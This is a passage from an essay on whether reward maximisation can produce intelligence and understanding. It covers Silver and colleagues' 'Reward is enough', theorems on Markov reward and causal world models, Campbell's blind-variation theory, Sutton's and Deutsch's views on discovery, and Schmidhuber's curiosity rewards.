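The second step follows from the first, but the fourth does not follow from the others, because an agent may need an ability it cannot reach from where it starts. When sailors brought rats and pigs to Mauritius, dodos needed new ways to protect their eggs but died out instead. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They claim that learning will succeed in practice in environments like ours.

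The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat objected that the argument is circular. If a "good" agent is by definition one that gets a lot of reward, and getting it takes intelligence, then a good agent must be intelligent. This objection is fair for the second step, which would be true in any world, but it does not apply to the conjecture about learning, which could be false.

Silver and colleagues say that a squirrel maximising survival time, minimising pain or maximising reproductive success would develop much the same abilities as one minimising hunger. If so, an engineer need not find exactly the right reward. But nobody can tell from a squirrel's abilities which reward it maximises, or whether it maximises any single reward.

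Roitblat's other objection was that an action must exist before reward can select it. The usual reply is that complicated actions are made of simple ones that the agent can already perform. A program that can press 27 keys (the letters and a space) can already type any sentence, including a statement of a new theory. But it has to type the sentence before anyone can reward it. There are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters, and a program that tried a billion a second would take about a hundred times the age of the universe to try them all. It would need at most 540 attempts if it received a point for each correctly placed character, but whoever awarded those points would already have to know the sentence.

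So the objection is wrong about what is possible, but it does show that learning depends heavily on where the attempts come from and whether there is any reward along the way. Silver and colleagues agree that reward along the way matters, and write that an agent facing a very long stream of experience could not learn without intermediate feedback. They also point out that an agent can learn from everything it observes, not only from the reward, and can build a world model to plan with.

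Vacslav Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that the hypothesis overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that it descends from behaviourism, but say that a reinforcement learning agent can construct and use an internal state. They still have to explain what the reward is in the case of people, a problem Skinner also faced.

Samuel Alexander (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Learn Itself?*, asks whether any environment would reward an agent for designing reinforcement learning agents. People can design them, so an artificial general intelligence should be able to as well. One answer is that the pebble collector would benefit from building better pebble collectors. But designing general agents also requires judging how a design would do in environments that nobody has tried. The reward for pebbles might lead an agent to learn this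 skill, but only if narrower designs stopped being good enough.

### One number or several

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, objects to the assumption that reward is a single number, or scalar. The alternative is a vector, a list of separate scores. An autonomous taxi might receive separate scores for safety, punctuality and energy use.

With separate scores, the owner can later change how much each one counts. If the taxi has learned only from a combined score, a 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether the trip was slow and safe or fast and dangerous. Silver and colleagues can reply that the taxi may observe its speed and near misses without receiving them as rewards. It could then learn to predict them separately, and use those predictions when its priorities change. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives,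 and that a general method for maximising a single reward is preferable to special methods for special cases.

We can determine mathematically whether a single number can represent every sensible combination of goals, but the answer depends on what the reward can be based on and what counts as a sensible goal.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action, and perhaps the state that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward. Singh and Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

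They considered three ways for a designer to say what she wants. She can list the acceptable policies, rank policies from better to worse, or rank particular sequences of states and actions. For each, they found environments and tasks for which no Markov reward gives the right result. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, that rewards and policies are deterministic, and that the discount factor is part of the environment. They judged policies by their total expected reward from the starting state, and ignored how rewards affect the speed of learning.

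Suppose a cleaning robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a bathroom, and has a red cloth and a blue cloth. To avoid spreading germs, it should always use one cloth in the kitchen and the other in the bathroom, but it doesn't matter which is which. Let $K_{red}$ be the total reward it gets from using the red cloth in the kitchen, and so on. The designer wants both $K_{red} + B_{blue}$ and $K_{blue} + B_{red}$ to be larger than either $K_{red} + B_{red}$ or $K_{blue} + B_{blue}$. But

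$$(K_{red} + B_{blue}) + (K_{blue} + B_{red}) = (K_{red} + B_{red}) + (K_{blue} + B_{blue})$$

so the two acceptable policies cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are. Abel and colleagues give the similar example of a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

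The cleaning example is easy to repair. If the robot's state includes the colour of the cloth it used last, the designer can reward it for changing cloths between rooms. Silver and colleagues already allow for this, because they define the environment so that the next observation, including the reward, can depend on the whole history. So the theorem shows that a designer's description of the state may leave something out, but it does not refute the hypothesis that reward is enough. Abel and colleagues left for future work the question of whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

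### When goals reduce to reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took the opposite approach and asked what goals would have to be like for the reward hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms:

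- Given any two gambles, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- If you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
- If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin that gives you an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that gives you a banana or chocolate.
- If you rank an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, then some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to you as a banana.
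- Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they are enough to give every history a utility. The designer could then pay the agent the change in utility at each step, but to work this out she might have to remember everything that had happened. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. If $t$ is a step and $h$ is the history that follows it, then

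$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $u$ is the utility and $r$ the reward. This is the discounted sum used in reinforcement learning, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

The cleaning robot example breaks the fifth axiom because the better cloth for the bathroom depends on which one the robot used in the kitchen: blue is better after red, and red is better after blue. Multiplying a difference by $\gamma$ can reduce it to zero but cannot change its sign.

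Bowling and colleagues also show that a goal with a firm limit can break the third axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible, provided that its average safety margin is not below zero. Plan A earns 4 with a margin of 0, and plan B earns 5 with a margin of −1, so the company prefers A. Leaving the taxi in the garage earns 0 with a margin of +1. If a fair coin decides between the garage and the plan, the company earns 2 on average with a margin of 0.5 under plan A, and 2.5 with a margin of 0 under plan B. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B.

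Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. A critic could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow, since companies and regulators often set limits like this. According to a result by Miura that Bowling and colleagues cite, vector rewards can express strictly more than scalar ones, but doing so violates at least one of the axioms.

Attitudes to risk can also be a problem for Markov rewards. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its average total is 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts three times the variance from the average should choose the opposite, since 1 is more than 0.75, but it can only do so if it remembers the first number. *On the Limitations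 of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a robot has a modal task if it must always be able to get home, whether or not it goes there.

Psychologists have found that people often violate the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the theorem is about goals, not how well people pursue them. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address Deutsch's claim that thinkers invent and replace their goals. The theorem assumes a fixed preference over every possible history. If somebody gives up an ambition because of an argument, either their preference has changed, which the theorem does not cover, or they always had a deeper preference that favoured giving it up in those circumstances.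 That deeper preference would have to rank lives that nobody has yet imagined. The theorem shows how to turn such a preference into a reward, but it gives no reason to think people have one.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

Two further theorems, more relevant to understanding, show what can be learned about the world from the behaviour of an agent that performs well in a wide range of circumstances. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A causal model represents which things affect which others, so it can be used to predict what would happen if somebody intervened.

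They give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have all had a certain treatment, and must judge their risk without first experimenting on them. A simplified version with numbers shows how an observer can work out what she knows about infection rates and the treatment's effect from her decisions alone. Suppose flagging a patient as high-risk is worth 4 if the patient has an infection and −1 if not, while not flagging is worth 0. She should flag patients when the infection rate is above 0.2. Suppose she is then asked what she would do if some other intervention had cleared the infection from a random fraction of the patients. If she stops flagging when that fraction reaches a half, the original infection rate must be 0.4, because half of 0.4 is 0.2. Suppose that for a ward where nobody has had the treatment, she stops only when the fraction reaches three quarters.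 The infection rate there must be 0.8, so the treatment halves it.

The proof uses many questions of this kind to reconstruct the whole network of causes that bear on the outcome, including those the agent does not observe. The reconstruction is perfect if the agent's decisions are. When the decisions fall slightly short, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also showed that, conversely, an accurate enough causal model can be used to work out good decisions for any goal that depends on the same variables.

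The proof makes demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with every intervention that changes a variable without reference to the others, and with random mixtures of these interventions. Its decision must also affect how well it does but not the environment. Flagging a patient meets this condition, but moving a chess piece does not. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, going by its title, claims the same result "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect the environment. The result also has exceptions for finely balanced environments in which a cause makes no difference to the expected outcome.

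The theorem gives some support to Silver and colleagues by making precise one version of their claim that agents need knowledge in rich environments. But Richens and Everitt warn that a simple reward signal is not necessarily enough for an agent to learn a causal model, even if the agent has an incentive to learn one. A learner that knows only that a disease and a symptom tend to occur together generally cannot tell which causes the other without further assumptions or the result of an intervention. This favours agents that act over systems that learn only from records, as Sutton would expect, though it doesn't guarantee that an agent will try the right intervention.

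### What an agent must know to achieve many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that faces many goals in one unchanging environment. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding the engineer.

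They proved that anyone who could ask such an agent enough either-or questions could recover the probability that any given action leads from one state to another. Suppose a door opens 80 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it, and then closes by itself. The robot can succeed in either of two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open at most 50 times in 100 pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than 50 times. A competent robot turns right. If the threshold is raised from 50 to 95, it turns left. It switches at a threshold of around 80, which reveals the probability that a push opens the door.

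The theorem limits how far the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ can be from the true one, $P$:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle. The failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible agent, so $\delta = 0.2$ means the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 80 per cent of the best agent's. For the door, with $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most 0.1 when $n = 41$ and at most 0.01 when $n = 4{,}001$. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of subgoals.

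The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where the agent sees only part of the state. The original theorem holds however the agent was trained. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, its policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

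They tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on varying amounts of recorded random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences of subgoals. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is far simpler than a real kitchen.

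The guarantee is also weaker for rare events. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $n = 41$, an event with a true probability of 1 per cent could have a probability of 0 or 3 per cent in the recovered model. An agent can ignore many rare events and still do well, but in science a small discrepancy may be the only sign that a theory is wrong. The error in Kepler's third law is an example, although ignoring it would make little difference for most practical purposes.

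Coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment, as Richens and colleagues point out by comparing the two theorems. A sailor who knows that low barometer readings accompany bad weather can use this to plan any number of voyages. If somebody tampers with the barometer, the sailor also needs to know that the barometer doesn't cause the weather.

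### Whether a world model is an explanation

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term "world model" for learned simulators and models that generate video, among other things, and even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. In this last sense, an agent may contain a model without representing it anywhere as a separate object. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

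A tide table could be very useful to the pebble collector. A long enough table contains enough information to work out the length of the lunar month, since the highest tides come about twice in each one. But it contains no reference to the moon and no explanation of why there are tides. The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent are similar. They are something like Deutsch's imaginary oracle, which predicts without explaining, but limited to the small world they cover.

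A causal model is closer to an explanation. If the pebble collector builds a barrier across the bay, the old tide table may be useless, and the collector will need to know what the tides depend on. Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a causal model of the system. They contrast this with AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to a study they cite, did not improve understanding of how proteins fold.

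In the example of Verne's icebergs, a complete causal model would include the southern continent, because the theorem requires the variables to contain every common cause, seen or unseen. An agent that coped with every possible change to the land, the ice and the sea would have to act as if it knew about the continent. But the theorem assumes an agent that already copes with these changes, and does not explain how an agent that had only seen icebergs could come to think of land.

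## Whether trial and error is already conjecture and criticism

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had an answer to how someone who had only seen icebergs could come to think of land. People try out ideas without knowing which will work, and keep one that does. He called this blind variation and selective retention, and set it out in a 1960 paper and again in a 1974 essay on Popper's philosophy. He thought a species adapting, a rat learning a maze and a scientist inventing a theory all follow this pattern. If so, reinforcement learning and the method of conjecture and criticism may be the same process, and Sutton and Deutsch may disagree less than they seem to.

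### Campbell's common pattern

Campbell's last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), restates his three conditions: a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting among the variants, and a way of preserving and reproducing the ones selected. In evolution, these are mutation, differences in survival and reproduction, and inheritance. In Popper's schema, they are guessing, eliminating errors, and keeping the theory that survives. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* adds "generate and test", the name that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, used in their theory of problem solving.

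According to Campbell, Popper's first model for the growth of knowledge was trial-and-error learning, and Popper later wrote that knowledge grows in the same way from the amoeba to Einstein.

Campbell used "blind" to mean that a real gain in knowledge goes beyond what the learner could have foreseen, so the tries that succeed are based on no more knowledge than the ones that fail. He did not mean that the tries are random. He later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", which is closer to Popper, but the new word never caught on.

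People rarely guess blindly. A mechanic does not check the muffler when a car won't start. Campbell answered this objection by arguing that the mechanic's good sense is knowledge from earlier trial and error, which narrows the search without supplying the new solution. Gary Cziko's chapter *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, in *Without Miracles* (1995), illustrates such shortcuts with a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house. He can feel his way along the walls, but with a cane he trips over less furniture, and with a device that turns distances into musical tones he can search the room without moving. Thinking is a further shortcut, since someone who wants to fit a piano into the living room can rearrange the furniture in their head before lifting anything.

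On this view, pre-training gives a language model an enormous stock of shortcuts, and anything new still has to come from guessing beyond them. This is hard to dispute, partly because it is close to a tautology. If existing knowledge does not determine an idea, something else must. We can't infer from it whether a particular learner's guesses will be any good.

The theory has also proved hard to test. Campbell did no psychological experiments on it. Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who did most to revive it, predicted that the proportion of a creator's works that succeed would not depend on how many they produce. Several studies have challenged this, and Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, concedes that he distorted the theory when he applied it to finished works instead of single thoughts. He now defines the creativity of an idea as

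$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the person would have come up with it straight away, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how much they already knew about its usefulness. All three are between 0 and 1. An idea with $p = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$ scores about 0.41.

This carries over to reinforcement learning quite naturally, where $p$ is the policy's probability for an action and $v$ is the reliability of the value function's estimate. But a find gets the perfect score of 1 only if it is useful, wholly unexpected and due entirely to luck. Newton's theory would score lower if he had good reasons to think it would work, and explaining anything would not raise its score.

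### Animals that test their ideas first

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), sorted creatures by where their trial and error takes place. A Darwinian creature has a fixed design, and natural selection tests it by letting it live or die. A Skinnerian creature tries various actions and repeats the ones that bring reinforcement. A Popperian creature first tries actions out on an inner model of the world, so it can reject a dangerous one without risking its life. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses tools that others have made, above all words.

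AlphaZero is Skinnerian when training adjusts it after wins and losses, and Popperian when it searches through continuations before choosing a move. Since one program can do both, learning from reward and testing a possibility before acting on it are not deeply opposed.

The name "Popperian" gives such creatures too much credit. A cat that judges a jump before making it tests the jump against its model of the kitchen, but it need not test the model. Popper's scientists do test their models, which makes them what Dennett calls Gregorian creatures, because they usually need words to do it. Once a theory is written down, other people can criticize it.

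### Sutton's account of discovery

Sutton's talk *AI Creativity and Discovery*, posted in May 2026, comes very close to Campbell's view. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, a pattern he finds in evolution, the scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning. He tells an old joke about a reviewer who calls a work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this applies to models trained only to reproduce examples. In his view, when their output is good, it is usually because the examples were good. When the output goes beyond the examples, the model has no way to evaluate it, so a valuable new idea may appear and be lost.

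Sutton credits several AI systems with true creativity, including AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold, the theorem prover AlphaProof, the racing program GT Sophy, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He says they all go beyond pure generation because they also have a way to evaluate what they generate, such as whether a game is won, a proof is valid or a program runs. A person can also do the evaluating, for example by picking the best of several generated images.

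The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* objects that these are features of whole systems, not of models. Claude Code is built around a language model, and it can discover things in Sutton's sense once it can run tests on what it writes. The objection is fair, and Sutton's own examples seem to support it. A model trained mostly on human text can produce variations while a compiler evaluates them.

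AlphaFold is more of a problem for him. DeepMind trained it largely on protein structures that experimenters had already worked out. In this kind of training, the backpropagation algorithm calculates from each error which way to change every weight in the network. Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of the same book, classes this as instruction, not selection. Cziko's example of instruction is a locksmith who puts a blank key into a lock and files it wherever the lock leaves a mark, rather than trying many keys and keeping one that turns. If AlphaFold makes discoveries, a system can acquire the ability to make them largely without trial and error.

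Sutton could reply that AlphaFold also evaluates its predictions, since it estimates how reliable they are and can rank several of them. But it learned to do this from examples too. If evaluation learned from examples counts, a language model that learned to grade its own answers that way would also qualify, and his distinction would no longer exclude supervised learning. He could say instead that the researchers did the selecting when they tried many designs and kept the ones that predicted well, but the same kind of selection goes into nearly all software.

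It seems simpler to conclude that the joke is too strict. A model that has learned a real regularity from its examples can be right about other cases, so its output can be new and good before anybody checks it. AlphaFold does this when it predicts a protein shape that nobody has measured. But if the regularity does not hold for an unusual protein, only a check can reveal that. Sutton's emphasis on evaluation explains how a system discovers its errors more convincingly than it explains where good new ideas come from.

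### One learning step, worked through

Suppose an agent has two options, A and B. It keeps a number for each, called a preference and written $H$, and both start at zero. The probability of choosing A is

$$\pi_A = \frac{e^{H_A}}{e^{H_A} + e^{H_B}} = 0.5$$

The agent tries A and receives a reward of 1. A policy-gradient method, the family of methods to which RLVR belongs, compares this reward $R$ with a baseline $b$, typically the average reward so far. Take $b = 0.5$ and a step size $\alpha$ of 1. The preferences change by

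$$\Delta H_A = \alpha (R-b)(1-\pi_A) = 0.25, \qquad \Delta H_B = -\alpha (R-b)\,\pi_B = -0.25$$

The new probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62.

All of Campbell's conditions are present. The agent's random choice supplies variation, the comparison with the baseline provides selection, and the new preferences preserve the result. A was also a blind try in Campbell's sense, because the agent had no reason to prefer it.

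Suppose there is also an option C with a probability of only 0.001, and A and B share the rest equally. The agent tries A again and this time gets nothing. A's failure raises B's probability from just under 0.5 to 0.62 but lowers C's slightly, from 0.00100 to 0.00097. Even if C is by far the best option, that makes no difference until the agent tries it, which takes a thousand attempts on average at a probability of 0.001. If C is not among the agent's options at all, more attempts don't help.

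This slightly understates what modern systems can do, because a neural network does not keep a separate number for each option. A chess program that wins after placing a rook on one open file may become more likely to place a rook on another, even if it has never done so. But success with one option carries over to untried options only if they resemble it, and Verne's southern continent does not resemble an iceberg.

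The options can also be combinations. Cziko distinguishes choosing among ten keys that somebody hands you from making new keys out of parts of the ones that worked best. Repeated over many rounds, the second kind of selection can produce things that nobody listed in advance. Evolution works this way, and so does a language model that builds its answers token by token. Sutton also wants to apply the idea to the learner's own structure. According to The Decoder, he complains that standard neural networks get most of their variation from their random initial settings and tend to become rigid later, and he wants networks that keep trying new internal parts and discarding the useless ones.

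Reinforcement learning is a form of variation and selective retention. Whether it is also conjecture and criticism depends on what it selects, how informative its feedback is, and whether it can change its own standards.

### Two farmers with the same harvest

Suppose one farmer in ancient Greece believes the myth that winter comes because Demeter is grieving for her daughter, and another believes it comes because the earth's axis is tilted. Both sow their wheat in November, harvest it in early summer and get the same crop. If the crop is the reward, the update in the last example would strengthen both farmers' habits equally, and a thousand more years of farming in Greece would not favour one theory over the other.

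Then both farmers move to southern Australia. The one who believes the myth sows in November as usual, and the hot, dry summer ruins the crop. The other works out that the seasons must be reversed, sows in May, and has a good harvest. Their rewards now differ, but not for long. After one bad year, the first farmer can copy the neighbours' dates, or decide that Demeter's grief drives the warmth southwards. From then on the two earn the same reward again, although the first farmer still doesn't know why there are seasons.

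An agent that had to get the dates right the first time, in one new place after another, would need something better than the myth. The theorems about world models make a version of this precise. But a farmer with the rule "south of the equator, add six months" could still plant on the same dates as a farmer with the tilt theory. The rule is useless on Mars, whose axis is tilted by about 25 degrees. The tilt theory correctly implies that Mars has seasons, which are nearly twice as long as ours.

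People who can argue about the two theories can criticize them without leaving Greece or losing a harvest. They can ask why the story needs Persephone, or why Demeter's grief should make the noon sun lower in the sky. Deutsch thinks scientists reject most bad theories this way, because the theories are bad explanations, without testing them. The reward for farming cannot reject theories this way because it affects them only through what the farmers plant.

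*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) makes a related complaint, arguing that Campbell's theory is "opaque to organization" and so cannot explain how something inside an animal comes to stand in for the world and regulate what the animal does. The two farmers illustrate this, since they differ only in how their beliefs are organised.

A defender of the reward account can answer that arguing is also behaviour, so it can be rewarded. If somebody rewarded the farmers for their explanations instead of their wheat, the farmer with the myth would do badly even without leaving home. This is correct and removes any objection in principle to selecting theories by reward. But the selected theories can be no better than the judge's idea of a good explanation, at least until something corrects the judge.

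### How much the feedback says

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a learner can get from a pass or a fail. If the chance of passing is $q$, the result carries on average

$$I = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2 (1-q)$$

bits of information. This is greatest at even odds, when it equals 1 bit. If the chance of passing is one in a thousand, it is only about 0.011 bits. A pass would then be very informative, at about 10 bits, but nearly every attempt fails, and a failure that everyone expected says almost nothing.

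Cziko describes a thief trying to guess the four-digit PIN of a stolen bank card. There are 10,000 possibilities, so the thief needs 13.3 bits of information, and the first guess provides about 0.0015 bits on average. With unlimited guesses, the thief would need about 5,000 attempts on average. If the machine showed which digits were right, ten attempts would always be enough.

Other observations can carry much more information than a pass or fail. A thermometer reading that could equally well have been any of a thousand values carries about 10 bits. When a 500-line program fails a test, the failure alone carries at most 1 bit, but an error message that identifies the faulty line carries about 9, if every line was equally suspect. Criticism may still differ from reward in more than the amount of information it carries.

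The comparison is less favourable to Popper than that, because a refutation can also show that a theory is wrong without showing which part is wrong. If an expedition had reached the South Pole and found no land, that would have refuted Verne's theory, but it would not have shown whether he was wrong about how icebergs form or about where most of them are. The reward account also allows an agent to learn from things other than its reward.

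The difference lies more in what the learner can do with an observation. Somebody who knows that glaciers form on land can use a piece of rock embedded in an iceberg as a clue about where the iceberg came from. An agent that only wants to steer around icebergs can ignore the rock, since neither seeing it nor being rewarded for safe steering gives the agent a reason to think it matters.

Thinkers also select heavily among their ideas before they get any feedback from the world. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described drinking black coffee one evening and lying awake while ideas collided in his head until pairs of them locked together. He thought that the unconscious mind forms combinations blindly and that only the harmonious ones reach consciousness. His sense of beauty served roughly as a value function. This leaves open where such a sense comes from and what happens if it is mistaken.

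### Whether the standard can change

Campbell arranged the processes that produce knowledge into eleven levels, from genetic adaptation at the bottom to science at the top. The selector at one level is often a product of selection at another. For example, natural selection made harmful things painful, so an animal can learn to avoid them before they kill it. Principia Cybernetica Web describes this as a nested hierarchy, in which a selector that has survived can itself vary and undergo selection.

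So a standard can change within Campbell's scheme. Engineers can copy this arrangement by training an agent on one reward while a slower process adjusts that reward to improve some other score. The slower process can correct the agent's reward but not the score it is improving, and adding another level would only move the fixed standard further up. Deutsch claims that thinkers have no such top level.

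Standards cannot all change at once. Campbell required a consistent selection process, and improvements could not build up if the standard changed at every trial. Scientists who argue about whether a theory is simple enough temporarily take other standards for granted, such as that it should not contradict itself. The conjecture account needs only the weaker claim that no standard is permanently exempt from criticism. A system with a fixed reward can meet this condition for every standard except the reward itself, and the two sides disagree about whether that exception matters.

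Campbell gave the best reason not to make too much of the common pattern. Some of his relatives belonged to independent churches in the Appalachian Bible belt, and he noticed that variation, selection, reproduction and splitting into new species described those churches as well as they described science. Languages also branch as species do, but Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, and Romanian with a few extra words would do just as well there. In *Evolution and Cognition*, he concluded that the analogy with biological evolution does not justify scientific beliefs. Their justification depends on whether the things they are about helped to select them, or whether people kept them for other reasons, such as holding their group together. He also repeated the sociologist Georg Simmel's old warning that "true" and "useful" become confused in evolutionary accounts of knowledge.

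If a church, a language and a laboratory can all fit the pattern of variation, evaluation and retention, then the fact that reinforcement learning also fits it does not show that reinforcement learning produces understanding. Sutton and Deutsch can agree on the pattern and still disagree about everything that depends on the evaluation.

### The argument from evolution

Evolution is nevertheless the strongest evidence that selection without understanding can lead to understanding. Natural selection produced people without any guessing at explanations or criticism of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes the study of how the mechanisms of thought evolved from the view that ideas themselves grow by an evolutionary process. This argument can blur the two. Someone could accept that blind selection produced brains but deny that brains think by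 the same process.

Deutsch argues that people evolved the ability to explain because it helped them learn existing skills, such as making clothes and fires. To copy a complicated skill, a learner has to guess what each action is for. Most people assume instead that evolution favoured the best innovators, but Deutsch objects that there was almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation, nobody benefited from progress, so its benefits cannot have shaped the brain.

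He then has to explain why these brains did not start inventing things at once. He answers that cultures survive when people copy them faithfully, and that for most of prehistory they ensured this by training children out of any wish to do things differently. In his view, people could create explanations long before they used that ability for much besides conforming.

This is an ingenious story, but the evidence for it is thin. Deutsch infers the suppression from the lack of progress, because he is sure that creative people would otherwise have innovated. Small, scattered populations might also explain the lack of progress, if good ideas often died with the few people who had them. Deutsch grants that population matters but says it has never been the biggest factor. His example is ancient Athens, which achieved much more than the rest of the world at the time. But Athens was a single city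 and had writing, so it is weak evidence about the Stone Age.

If the story is true, it supports the reward account more than Deutsch might want. The ability to explain would have appeared because it served copying, much as the squirrel's memory serves to keep it from going hungry. The story is less encouraging about using such pressures to build creative minds, because they also kept people from creating much for a very long time. Deutsch says nobody knows how to stop this from happening again in a simulated world. A company that rewarded its programs for reproducing what people do might conceivably get a mind that had learned not to use its ability to explain things.

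There are other reasons to be careful about what evolution proves. As far as anyone knows, it has produced explainers only once in about four billion years, although it has produced eyes many times. Our own existence doesn't show that it was likely to produce explainers, since anybody who asks the question must live on a planet where it did. Natural selection also has no fixed score, because what helps an animal reproduce depends on its rivals, predators and prey, which are evolving too. AlphaZero faces a little of this because its opponent improves as it does, but the game stays the same.

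In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also questions whether computer simulations of evolution have created any knowledge, because the programmer may have unknowingly supplied it when choosing what could vary and what would count as success. His doubt is about particular programs, not about what natural selection has already done.

### Rewards for curiosity

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has spent decades on an idea that seems to connect the two accounts. Around 1990 he proposed rewarding an agent for finding things out, in addition to any reward from outside. His earliest version rewarded the agent when its predictions were wrong, to draw it towards what it did not know. A well-known flaw is that the agent can get rewarded forever for watching static on an untuned television, because static is impossible to predict.

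His later versions pay for improvement instead. In one form, the reward is

$$r = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

where $L$ is the number of bits the agent needs to store everything it has observed, including whatever model it uses to compress the observations. Suppose one of the Greek farmers has recorded the height of the noon sun every day for ten years, and the list takes up 40,000 bits. He then finds a formula for the yearly cycle, and the formula and its remaining errors take up 5,000. That earns him 35,000. Reading the same list again earns nothing, because there is no further improvement, and ten years of static would earn nothing either, because no formula shortens it. An agent with this reward gets bored both with what it already knows and with what it cannot learn.

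Several differences between reward and criticism are smaller here. The reward goes to a model of the world as well as to an action, it comes in degrees, and the designer doesn't have to know the answer. It can even favour a theory that contradicts its predecessor. Newton's theory accounts for small departures from Kepler's laws that an astronomer would otherwise have to store one by one, so with enough accurate data, replacing Kepler's laws with Newton's theory would earn a reward.

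A formula for the height of the sun does not explain the seasons, and the farmer could have found it without thinking about the earth's axis. But if he also had records from Egypt, Britain and southern Australia, storing a separate formula for each place would take more space than necessary. A tilted globe would give the height of the sun everywhere from each place's latitude and a single angle. With broad enough observations, the shortest description may be close to the best explanation, and the tilt theory would replace the myth without anyone having to farm in the wrong season.

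But the farmer gets the curiosity reward only after he has thought of the globe, so he still depends on whatever produces his guesses, just as the agent with option C did. Novelty search tries to get more varied guesses by rewarding a program simply for doing something different. And the agent can never question whether it should want compression. A historian may think the causes of one particular war matter a great deal, even though knowing them would hardly shorten a description of anything else.

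## Experiments on how animals and people learn

Both sides make claims about animals and people as well as machines. Sutton holds that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that imitation adds little. Deutsch holds that people learn by guessing at explanations, even when they pick up skills from each other, and that rewards imposed from outside badly damage creative thought. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested much of this, though rarely with this dispute in mind.

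### Dopamine and errors of prediction

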